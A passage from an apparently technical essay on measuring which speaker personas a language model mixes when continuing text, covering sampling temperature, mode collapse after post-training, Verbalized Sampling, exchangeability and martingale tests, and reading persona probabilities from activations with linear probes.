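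Longer continuations usually make the speaker easier to identify. The experimenter can also score each continuation under every persona, as in likelihood scoring, instead of forcing one label on it. The estimate is then the set of persona weights that makes the continuations as a whole most probable. A continuation that suits the lawyer and the teenager equally well has almost no effect on the result. The method relies on the model's likelihoods, so a caricatured lawyer persona would still distort the estimate.

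### What temperature does

The expected share equals the posterior weight only if the program samples from the model's own probabilities. A temperature of *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results.

Suppose persona A has a posterior weight of 0.7 and begins with one of seven equally likely tokens, so each has an overall probability of 0.1. Persona B has a weight of 0.3 and always begins with one other token. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and then renormalizes them. A's seven tokens now total 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 and B's token has 0.09, so A's share of the samples falls from 70% to 0.07 / 0.16, or about 44%.

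| Temperature | Each of A's openings | B's opening | A's total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

When a model answers with a single label, such as "lawyer", a low temperature exaggerates the leading candidate's share. In this example it reduces that share, because temperature acts on tokens and B has the most probable token. Low temperatures favor speakers with stock phrases over speakers who vary their wording. In a longer text the program applies the temperature at every token, so no simple formula converts the observed shares back into the correct ones. The best solution is to sample at temperature 1.

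Truncated sampling causes a similar distortion. The common *top-p* setting keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen level and discards the rest. In the example, a level of 0.9 removes one of A's openings and reduces A's share to 67%, while a level of 0.5 leaves only two and reduces the share to 40%.

### How post-training narrows the spread

Even at a temperature of 1, a post-trained model can behave as if its temperature were lower. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety *mode collapse*.

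Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of it to the people who rate responses during post-training. They suggest that raters prefer text that sounds familiar, and model the reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* as its true quality plus α times its log-probability under the base model. Post-training often maximizes this reward with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Among responses of equal quality, the best policy under this objective is

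$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If α equals β, then γ is 2, which has the same effect as applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole responses. A's share in the example would again be 44%, but with the program's temperature at 1.

To check that α is positive, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. The response that was more probable under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These results support a positive α but don't establish its size, because they fitted α to log-probabilities averaged per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

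If this account is right, counting a chat model's continuations will understate the share of speakers who vary their wording. Under the persona selection model, post-training may really have moved weight from some personas to others, which would make the narrower count correct. Both explanations could be true at once.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of output diversity at each stage of training. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, using 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with publicly released intermediate versions. Their main measures compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. The effective number of different outputs fell by almost half. Zhang and colleagues found an even larger drop when comparing poems by a 70-billion-parameter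 Llama model with poems by Tulu 3, a post-trained version of it.

| Study | Task | Measure | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | 15 tasks, average | Effective number of outputs, out of 16 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Creative writing | Effective number of outputs, out of 16 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Poems | 100% minus average similarity | 45.4% | 10.8% |

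Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for every model, although the base model's developers recommend a temperature of 1. Using the same settings makes the comparison fair in one sense, but the lower temperature probably understates the base model's variety.

How much variety was lost depended heavily on the training data. One version of Olmo learned to reason by imitating worked solutions from two other models, and this stage removed 62% of the base model's variety. Another version then trained on examples from a wider range of sources and recovered some of it, ending that stage 38% below the base model. The next stage, which trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones, removed another 23 points. Versions that skipped imitation and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the variety on average. Imitating two models might well narrow a model's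 range of voices, but these measurements are of text and don't identify the speakers.

On story prompts, the reasoning version's vocabulary was much more varied than the base model's, but its stories were more alike, so wording was a poor guide to the loss of variety. Suppressing the written reasoning didn't restore the variety on most tasks. A language model acting as judge preferred the reasoning version's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

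Kang and colleagues' comparison of base and post-trained models comes closer to measuring speakers. They had seven base models and their post-trained versions each write a person's next turn in real conversations. If a model's mixture of speakers matches the real one, human text should be about as predictable to it, on average, as its own output. This was roughly true of the base models. For the post-trained models, their own text was very predictable and human text much less so. Failing this test shows that something is wrong, but a model with the wrong speakers could still pass, because the test only compares averages.

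Even a base model's mixture of speakers needn't match any real population. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) describes using base models to generate life stories from open questions such as "Tell me about yourself", so that each story can stand in for a survey respondent. The method then matches these imaginary people to the demographics of the population under study, which would be unnecessary if the sampled speakers already had the right demographics.

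### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Different chat models also give similar responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared their embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, so low temperature can't explain the repetition.

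These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good but different answers would be. Responses to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a weak baseline because they don't share a subject. Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs were above 0.8, compared with 61% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs when they used a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models repeat themselves, but less than the raw similarities suggest.

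There is also no human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect responses from people online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

The best-known example in the Hivemind study shows why labeling responses works better than plotting them. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, plotted the embeddings of the responses in two dimensions, and described two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues then had a language model label 2,150 responses from 43 of the models in the original project. The river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%, while more than 100 other comparisons each appeared rarely. In the responses they collected from 15 newer models, the river's share was 80.5%. Reducing the embeddings to two dimensions discarded most of the differences between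 those responses.

None of these experiments counted speakers. Many different people could say that time is a river, and one inventive poet could produce all the rare metaphors. Telling the models to be a poet known for startling imagery made their embeddings more varied, even though it gave them more information about who was supposed to be writing.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a method, *Verbalized Sampling*, that tries to recover the lost variety by changing the prompt. The prompt asks the model for several responses, typically five, each with a probability, and tells it to sample them from the full distribution. They reason that the most typical reply to "write a story" is a typical story, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of stories should contain a range of them.

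For a story beginning "Without a goodbye", all three examples from ordinary prompting are about a woman named Elara who vanishes and leaves a man named Liam behind. With Verbalized Sampling, the examples are about a farewell email, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses at his turntables. A tally of which characters appear would give completely different results for the two prompts. On poems, Verbalized Sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity after the preference-training stage, compared with 23.8% for ordinary prompting.

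More variety doesn't necessarily mean more accurate proportions. To test accuracy, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, then compared the averages from 10 trials with how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The two distributions were close, with a *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of 0.12 (0 would mean they were identical). But the web text frequencies measure how often people mention a state. The equivalent for speakers would be how often people mention someone, which can be very different from how much that person writes.

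In a more relevant test, models played someone whom another speaker was trying to persuade to donate to charity. Verbalized Sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to that of the real participants. Similarly, *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that on behavioral science tasks, most general-purpose models described the distribution of human responses more accurately than they reproduced it through repeated sampling. A chat model can evidently retain information about a population that its ordinary samples don't show.

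The benefit of Verbalized Sampling may not come from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for all the answers to questions that have many. After 50 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 89.8% with the simple request and 84.3% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 88.6% and 89.8%.

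The items in both kinds of list also aren't independent draws from the model's distribution over speakers, because the model can see the earlier items as it writes the later ones. Five separate continuations of "I shall be late" should include four by the lawyer on average, but a list of five that the model tries to make different might include only one or two. Adding up the stated probabilities for each speaker could correct this, but the result would be a verbalized probability, with all the weaknesses of that measure. The spread also depends on the instructions. When Zhang and colleagues asked for responses with probabilities below a chosen threshold, lowering the threshold made the responses more varied.

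## Does variety among continuations show uncertainty about the speaker or only random sampling?

Counting the speakers in a set of continuations assumes that the continuations differ because different people are speaking, but they can also differ because one person is unpredictable. If the speaker blames the train in one continuation and the traffic in another, they could be two different people or the same person on different mornings. Sampling produces both kinds of variety at any temperature, including 1.

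### Two models with the same first answer

Suppose a text introduces a speaker who answers a series of yes-or-no questions. One language model, the *mixed model*, behaves as if the speaker were equally likely to be someone who always says yes or someone who always says no. Another, the *coin-flip model*, behaves as if there were only one possible speaker, who answers every question at random.

If an experimenter generates 1,000 continuations and stops each one after the first answer, both models produce about 500 yeses. A larger sample wouldn't distinguish them, because both give the same probability of yes. The second answer does distinguish them. After one yes, the mixed model always answers yes again, because the first answer rules out the person who always says no, while the coin-flip model still answers yes half the time. Over ten questions, the mixed model can produce only two of the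 1,024 possible sequences of answers, while the coin-flip model gives all of them equal probability.

*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example with coins. One coin is fair, and the other lands on the same side every time, but which side is unknown before the first toss. Someone who wants as many heads as possible from a fixed number of tosses should start with the second coin, since one toss shows whether to keep using it. A forecaster who looks only one toss ahead has no reason to prefer either coin. So each sampled continuation has to be long enough to include several pieces of evidence about its speaker.

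Most speakers are less extreme. If one speaker says yes 80% of the time and the other 20%, a first yes raises the probability of the yes-leaning speaker from 50% to 80%. The chance of a second yes is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

### Correlation within a continuation

The same reasoning gives a test for any two features of a continuation. Let $a_k$ be the probability that persona *k* shows feature *A*, such as answering yes to a certain question, and let $b_k$ be the same for feature *B*. If the two features are independent once we know the persona, then

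$$p(A,B) - p(A)\,p(B) = \sum_k p(k)\,a_k b_k - \Big(\sum_k p(k)\,a_k\Big)\Big(\sum_k p(k)\,b_k\Big)$$

where p(k) is the posterior after the original text. The right side is the *covariance* of $a_k$ and $b_k$ across the personas, which measures how far they rise and fall together. With only one persona it is zero. When *A* and *B* are answers to the same question asked twice, it is the variance of the personas' yes-rates. For the 80% and 20% speakers, that is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09.

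The earlier posterior of 80% lawyer and 20% teenager gives a less artificial example. Suppose the lawyer uses full punctuation in 90% of messages and the teenager in 20%, and that the lawyer mentions a meeting in 40% and the teenager in 10%. Continuations with full punctuation will then mention a meeting 38% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. This gap would be easy to miss with 100 continuations, where it is only about 1.9 standard errors, but it grows to about 3.7 with 400.

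Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use the left side of the equation to find out what a model doesn't know. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and measure how much seeing one answer improves its forecast of the other. They call using the first answer this way cheating, because an expert who already knows how the answers are distributed gains nothing from it. They prove that if the forecasts for pairs are calibrated, the covariance between the two answers shows how much the true probabilities vary among the cases the model can't tell apart. The same calculation can be done with an ordinary language model, but the guarantee doesn't apply because the model hasn't been trained on such pairs.

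Features of a continuation can be correlated for reasons other than who the speaker is. Anyone who mentions a meeting is likely to mention a colleague too, so those two features are correlated even for a single persona. Format can also cause a correlation, because emails have more punctuation than text messages and mention meetings more often. The experimenter should therefore fix the format in the prompt and choose traits that are connected only through the speaker, such as punctuation and taste in music.

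A correlation of zero doesn't rule out a mixture either. The personas may all behave alike on one of the two traits, or one pair of personas may cancel out another. Testing many pairs of traits makes it less likely that a mixture will go undetected for these reasons.

### Copying looks like a consistent speaker

Language models tend to repeat what is already in their context, which can make their answers look like those of a stable speaker. Suppose the coin-flip model has a 36% chance of copying its previous answer and otherwise answers at random. After one yes, its chance of another is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, or 68%, the same as for the mixture of 80% and 20% speakers.

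If the model copies only its most recent answer, the correlation falls from 0.36 between neighboring answers to 0.13 between answers two apart and 0.05 between answers three apart. This decline distinguishes copying from a mixture of speakers, where the correlation stays at 0.36 however far apart the answers are because the speaker doesn't change.

But a model may copy from all of its earlier answers. Suppose its probability of answering yes is always (yeses so far + 1) / (answers so far + 2). This looks like a crude habit of repeating common answers, but it is also exactly how a Bayesian would forecast the answers of a speaker whose yes-rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. For any sequence of answers, both descriptions give the same probability, so we can't tell them apart by collecting more answers to this kind of question.

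Reversed questions can distinguish uncertainty about the speaker from random sampling. Suppose the speaker is equally likely to be outgoing or shy. An outgoing speaker says yes to "Do you like parties?" 80% of the time and to "Would you rather stay at home?" 20% of the time. For a shy speaker, the percentages are swapped.

| After a yes to "Do you like parties?" | Chance of yes to "Do you enjoy big gatherings?" | Chance of yes to "Would you rather stay at home?" |
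|---|---|---|
| Mixture of an outgoing and a shy speaker | 68% | 32% |
| One speaker who answers at random | 50% | 50% |
| One speaker, with 36% copying | 68% | 68% |

The speakers in the original mixed model would also fail this control, since the answers of a person who says yes to everything are hard to distinguish from those produced by a copying habit. Personas who agree with some statements and disagree with others would be a better choice.

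Another control is to have a different character give the first answer. If that character's yes makes the speaker as likely to say yes as the speaker's own earlier yes did, the model is probably copying. The experimenter can also have the speaker answer with letters and change which letter means yes from one question to the next.

The strongest control uses features that share no wording. In Feng and Radmard's nonsense-question experiment, which comes close to this, yes-or-no answers changed the probability of dangerous advice. Copying "Yes" can't produce bad medical advice, so something more general must have linked the answers to the advice.

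### When a hidden variable is justified

Bruno de Finetti proved that a sequence of answers behaves as if a hidden variable lay behind it when the sequence is *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering it never changes its probability. "Yes, yes, no" must be as probable as "no, yes, yes". The answers needn't be independent. The mixed model's answers, for instance, are exchangeable even though the first one determines all the others.

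De Finetti proved that if an endless sequence of yes-or-no answers is exchangeable, there is exactly one distribution Π over yes-rates θ for which

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\, d\Pi(\theta)$$

where *s* is the number of yeses among the first *n* answers. In plain terms, the sequence has the same probabilities as if someone had drawn a yes-rate once, at the start, and then answered every question independently at that rate. If order carries no information, all a sequence can reveal is how often each answer occurs, and over an endless sequence this settles to a fixed proportion. That proportion is the hidden variable.

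The theorem therefore justifies talking about a hidden variable based on the model's predictions alone. The variable is only a yes-rate, though, so calling it a speaker needs further justification.

The sequence of answers must also be endless. Suppose a model balances its answers by always giving exactly one yes and one no, with either order equally likely. These two answers are exchangeable, but no mixture of speakers could always produce this pattern, because in a mixture one yes can never make another yes to the same question less likely.

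Ordinary prose isn't exchangeable. "Late be shall I" is much less probable than "I shall be late", and a story changes if its ending comes first. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) apply the theorem to larger units, such as whole documents or question-answer pairs, and say they don't expect it to hold for tokens. Their example is a patient answering questions about their mental health. Repeatedly generating the answers the patient hasn't given yet shows how uncertain the model is about the patient's condition.

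A shuffled questionnaire applies this to speakers. The experimenter gives the model a text and 30 questions for the text's speaker, shuffled anew for each run, and has the model answer all of them in one continuation. Shuffling makes the order of the questions uninformative, but the model's answers may still depend on it. Ye and Namkoong point out that the outputs of transformers, the networks behind current language models, aren't automatically independent of order, because transformers receive information about each token's position. The experimenter can test for this dependence by putting the same ten answered questions in several orders and comparing the model's forecasts for the eleventh answer. Even a good model of people should show small differences, because people's answers also depend on what they have just been asked.

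### Forecasts that shouldn't drift

A Bayesian reader can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. If they expected the next page to make the lawyer more probable, they should already consider the lawyer more probable.

After "I shall be late", the posterior probability that the speaker is the lawyer is 80%. In 8.8% of continuations, the next word is "cuz", which lowers the posterior to 9%. In the other 91.2%, it rises to about 87%. The average of these outcomes, weighted by how often they occur, is 80% again. A quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value is called a *martingale*.

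Researchers usually apply this idea to forecasts of answers. In that form, the *martingale property* is

$$p(A_{n+1} = a \mid A_1, \dots, A_n) = p(A_{n+k} = a \mid A_1, \dots, A_n)$$

for every *k*. The forecast for the next answer has to equal the forecast for an answer several steps later, averaged over everything the model might generate in between. Every exchangeable sequence has this property. Words in prose don't, because "late" is a likely word after "I shall be" and an unlikely one straight after that.

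If the model continues the text according to the mixture formula, the posterior over personas should be a martingale even in prose. An experimenter can test this without a questionnaire by generating many continuations, scoring the candidate speakers after 20 tokens and after 200, and averaging each candidate's posterior over the continuations. If the lawyer's average drifts from 80% to 60%, either the model isn't following the formula or the readout is wrong.

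*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) discusses models that simulate a population by generating one person after another in the same context. Later people in a run can legitimately differ from earlier ones, because the model should update on each person it adds, and only the average across runs has to stay the same.

*Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) turns the property into a way of measuring uncertainty. It treats uncertainty as the result of missing observations, since anyone who had all of a speaker's answers would know the speaker's yes-rate exactly. The experimenter therefore has the model generate a long run of the missing answers, records the yes-rate, and repeats the process. The distribution of rates across runs is the *martingale posterior*. In the mixed model, half of the runs have a rate of 100% and half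 have a rate of 0%. In the coin-flip model, every run ends up near 50%.

This separates two sources of variety. If $\bar\theta$ is the average yes-rate, the variance of a single answer is

$$\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta) = \mathrm{Var}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

The first term on the right is *epistemic* uncertainty about who is speaking, which more text from the same speaker would reduce. The second is *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness that remains even when the speaker is known.

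| | Variance of one answer | Reducible | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers who always say yes or always say no | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Speakers who say yes 80% or 20% of the time | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| One speaker who answers at random | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Real runs are finite, so some randomness remains in each measured rate. With 20 answers per run, the variance of the measured rates would still differ clearly, at about 0.098 for the 80% and 20% speakers and 0.0125 for the random speaker.

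A model can pass the martingale test without being a mixture of consistent speakers. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, point out that the martingale property doesn't imply exchangeability. Consider a model that starts with a 50% chance of yes and, after each answer, moves its forecast a quarter of the way toward that answer. Its expected next forecast always equals its current one, so it passes the test. But the order of answers affects the forecast, which is 47% after "yes, no" and 53% after "no, yes". In the long run this model always settles on one answer, and its martingale posterior is half "always yes" and half "always no", just as in the mixed model. Its early answers, however, often mix yes and no, which speakers of those two kinds would never do. A bias toward recent text could make a real model behave this way.

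### What language models do

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the martingale property on models that are now several generations old: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the simplest experiment, the prompt contained 50 binary digits from a source that produced ones 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. Each model continued the sequence many times, adding 25 or 100 digits each time. Falck and colleagues then checked whether the average drifted more than it would in continuations from a standard Bayesian model.

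Over 25 digits, most models stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 digits, more fell outside it. In a similar experiment with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data were short sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

Another experiment measured how fast the models' reducible uncertainty shrank as the prompt got longer. It shrank more slowly for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B than for a Bayesian model, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian model. Falck and colleagues suggest that training as an assistant may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 satisfied the martingale property less well than GPT-3 did on the digits.

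Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in a prompt isn't Bayesian. Their evidence is strong against exact Bayesian inference but weaker against an approximate version because, as they explain, small errors add up over a long run. A model with a 1% chance of going off course at each step will do so in about 22% of runs of 25 steps and 63% of runs of 100. Their data also had no speakers, and a model could be bad at continuing strings of random digits, which people rarely write, but better at keeping a character consistent.

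Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the property fails and measure how much the failure worsens prediction. Their measure is extra log-loss in *bits*, where predicting a fair coin flip gives a loss of one bit. After 256 zeros and ones, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than a Bayesian forecaster's, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011 bits higher. These figures include a small adjustment that keeps any probability from reaching zero. The models' forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the simple frequencies in the prompt, especially when the prompt was short. Chlon and colleagues traced the effect of order to the way the models encode position.

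Order can matter for measuring speakers even when the average loss is small. By an inequality in their paper, a loss of 0.020 bits is compatible with forecasts that typically differ by up to 17 percentage points between two orders of the same data. If the order of a questionnaire can change an answer that much, the experimenter should average over many orders before interpreting a correlation.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of random digits. They told Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B to answer the same question repeatedly in one continuation, one letter per line, and recorded the probability of each option at every step. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

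Kim, Lee and colleagues compare this to the warm-up period that some statistical simulations need, and argue that the model has a coherent belief but can't access it immediately. They found two ways to reduce the drift. One is *seeding*, which adds to the prompt a few answers the model gave to the same question in separate runs. The other is further training that rewards the model for early forecasts that match its later ones. The table shows Llama's accuracy on three collections of questions, with and without seeds.

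| | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once, in the usual way | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Repeated answers, one seed | 59.2% | 77.8% | 74.0% |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |

The second row makes it hard to believe that the settled probabilities are the model's real belief. On CommonsenseQA, repetition without seeds lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points. The prompt illustrated the output format with a mixture of letters, and a request for a string of answers may by itself suggest that they should vary. Once the model has written a varied string, that string is evidence that the answers vary, and the model's forecasts stay varied. Kim, Lee and colleagues describe a feedback loop of this sort as a possible explanation for the settling. They also acknowledge that the martingale property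 is necessary but not sufficient for a Bayesian interpretation, and that enforcing it didn't always improve calibration. With five seeds, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.25 to 0.13 on TinyMMLU but rose from 0.11 to 0.20 on CommonsenseQA.

This experiment did not study speakers, and using its seeding method to study them would be a mistake, because seeds from separate runs come from separately drawn speakers. In the mixed model, five seeds all agree only one time in 16. Otherwise they include both a yes and a no, a mix that neither of the two speakers would ever give, and the most sensible inference is that the speaker answers at random. Seeding would therefore make the mixed model look like the coin-flip model. Taking all the seeds from one continuation avoids this, as does discarding the first few answers.

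### The number-guessing test

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that claims to have a number in mind behaves as if it had one. They asked the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After a standard acknowledgement, they asked about one number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 7?" They ran 200 trials per number, each in a separate conversation.

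If the model has picked a number *X* and answers honestly, it says yes to *i* exactly when *X* = *i*. The yes-probabilities therefore have to add up to one:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} p(\text{yes} \mid \text{asked about } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} p(X = i) = 1$$

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was within 0.05 of zero, so they almost always answered no. Three came close to one: Llama-3.1-8B (0.98), an August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.09) and Llama-3.1-405B (1.20). Most of the yes answers were for 7, which is also people's favorite. That version of GPT-4o answered yes to 7 in about 60% of trials.

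Huang and colleagues interpret the failures as evidence that the models hadn't committed to a number. But a model should also pass if it had only a probability distribution over the numbers, as Shanahan and colleagues suggest in their discussion of 20 questions. If it gave 7 a probability of 30%, it would say yes to 7 in 30% of conversations, and the probabilities of a yes for the ten numbers would still add up to one. A failure therefore counts equally against an uncommitted mixture and a fixed choice, and a success doesn't distinguish between them.

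A less damaging explanation for the sums near zero is that the models always give the more probable answer, so they answer no to every number unless one has a probability above 50%. Huang and colleagues propose something similar, that the models respond to the low odds of any single guess being right. Such a model could have a good distribution that its yes-or-no answers don't show.

Other results are harder to explain. When Huang and colleagues changed the range of numbers for the August 2024 GPT-4o, the sum was 2.18 for three numbers and close to zero for 20 or more. With two numbers, it was exactly zero because the model answered "no" both when asked if it was thinking of 1 and when asked if it was thinking of 2. No distribution over the numbers fits these answers, and neither does always giving the likelier answer, since at most one number can be more than 50% probable. The sum for ten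 numbers was close to 1, at 1.09, but this looks like a coincidence.

In a longer game, Huang and colleagues asked the model to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself after 75 questions on average and finished 13.5% of games without a contradiction. The researchers attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they told the model at every step which object it was and gave it the correct rankings, it finished only 27.5% of games without a contradiction, so most of the failures must have another cause, such as mistakes in the comparisons.

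The same sum is a useful check on speakers. An experimenter can ask "Are you a lawyer?", "Are you a teenager?" and so on in separate runs, using categories that don't overlap and that together cover everyone. If the yes-rates add up to 0.1 or 2, rescaling them to 100% will produce numbers that look like a distribution but aren't one, so the results should include the original sum.

### More than one way to divide the same predictions

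Suppose a model passes all these tests. Its predictions may still not determine which personas it is mixing.

De Finetti's distribution is unique for an endless sequence, but an experimenter sees only short ones. Polson and Zantedeschi show that forecasts for the next *k* answers depend only on the first *k* *moments* of the distribution, which are the averages of θ, θ², ..., θᵏ. In their example, each of four components might fail. If every component has a failure rate of 10%, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. If the shared rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the forecast for any one component is still 10%, but all four fail together about 6.5 times as often.

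Speakers can be even harder to tell apart. Compare these two mixtures:

| Number of answers | Chance that all are yes: half say yes 80% of the time, half 20% | Chance that all are yes: 18% always say yes, 64% answer at random, 18% always say no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 26% | 26% |
| 4 | 20.6% | 22.0% |

One mixture has two moderate speakers and the other has three speakers, two of whom are extreme. Both mixtures give the same probability to every sequence of up to three answers, so their pairwise correlations also match. With four answers per continuation, an experimenter would need about 1,200 continuations to see a difference of two standard errors in how often all four agree. Longer continuations make the comparison much easier, because a speaker who says yes 80% of the time gives 20 yeses in a row only about 1% of the time.

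These examples assume that each speaker answers independently at a fixed rate. Without some such restriction, even the coin-flip model has no unique description. Its single random speaker is equivalent to an equal mixture of two people, one who says yes to the first question and one who says no, both of whom answer at random after that. Anyone can split any model's continuations this way, by the first answer or by the length of the tenth word, and call the groups personas. The averaged predictions will be exactly right, but the groups are bad personas because knowing a speaker's group doesn't help predict how the speaker will behave afterward.

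The tests can therefore show that something persistent links the parts of a continuation, and roughly how much of the variety it accounts for. They don't show how many personas there are or where one ends and the next begins. If a model associates formal punctuation with meetings, the tests also can't show whether it is mixing lawyer and teenager personas or continuously varying a single trait, such as age.

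## Can the distribution be read from the model's internal activations?

Sampling continuations takes many runs, and someone has to identify the speaker in each one. A model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while predicting the next token, are available after a single run on the prompt. If they encode the posterior over personas, an experimenter could read it directly. Classifiers trained on activations identify speakers and users with high accuracy, but it is much harder to show that their percentages are the probabilities the model itself assigns.

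### How a probe produces a probability

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, and each of its layers reads these lists and adds its results to them. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each list has 5,120 numbers.

To train a linear probe that distinguishes lawyers from teenagers, an experimenter runs the model over many texts by each and records the residual stream at one layer and one token, often the last. Call this list *h*. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

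$$p(\text{lawyer} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

$w \cdot h + b$ is the log-odds that the speaker is the lawyer, so 0 means 50% and 1.39 means 80%. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimize log-loss on the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged.

With more than two candidates, a probe can compute one score per candidate and rescale the scores to add up to 100%. Alternatively, each candidate can have a separate yes-or-no probe. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses separate probes for the gender of a chatbot's user, so its system can rate a user as neither male nor female, or as strongly both. Those ratings may describe some users well, but they aren't a distribution because they don't have to add up to 100%.

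Log-odds would be convenient for a network to store in this form because, under Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence adds to them. Researchers have found whole posteriors in the activations of small transformers trained on artificial sequences. An accurate probe isn't enough to establish the same for a large model trained on human text.

### Whose probability is it?

If a probe is trained well on texts labeled with their true authors, it estimates the probability that a lawyer wrote a text, given the model's activations. The calculation doesn't use the weight the model puts on the lawyer.

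The probe takes its prior from its training set. If half of the training texts are by lawyers, an ideal probe gives "I shall be late" a 92% probability of coming from a lawyer. If a quarter are, it gives 80%, even though the language model is the same. An experimenter can adjust the constant *b* to fit a different prior, but must find the language model's prior by some other method.

The model may also not use the information a probe finds. Activations retain much of the text the model has just processed, so a probe could identify the teenager from the word "cuz" even if the model hasn't inferred the speaker's identity. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reviews earlier findings that probes can be accurate even on networks with random weights, and that a network needn't use the information a probe decodes.

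For example, in Andreas's encyclopedia experiment, the classifier's 98% accuracy shows only that the activations preserved the relevant part of the text, because a program could do about as well without the network by counting how many of the first five propositions came from each set. Changing the activations changed what the network wrote, which is the evidence that it used this information.

A probe can recover an answer that the current speaker is unlikely to give. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, trained small transformers on arithmetic by invented agents. Some agents usually used the correct meaning of each operator, and others usually used a false one. The researchers then trained one probe to find the true answer and another to find the false answer, just before the model answered. The true-answer probe was right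 93% of the time for the least truthful agent, and the false-answer probe was right 79% of the time for the most truthful agent. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48% and 25%, respectively. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the agent. A probe for what the untruthful agent would say could therefore succeed even when the model gives that agent almost no weight.

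Changing the labels changes what the probe estimates.

| Label on each training text | What an ideal probe estimates |
|---|---|
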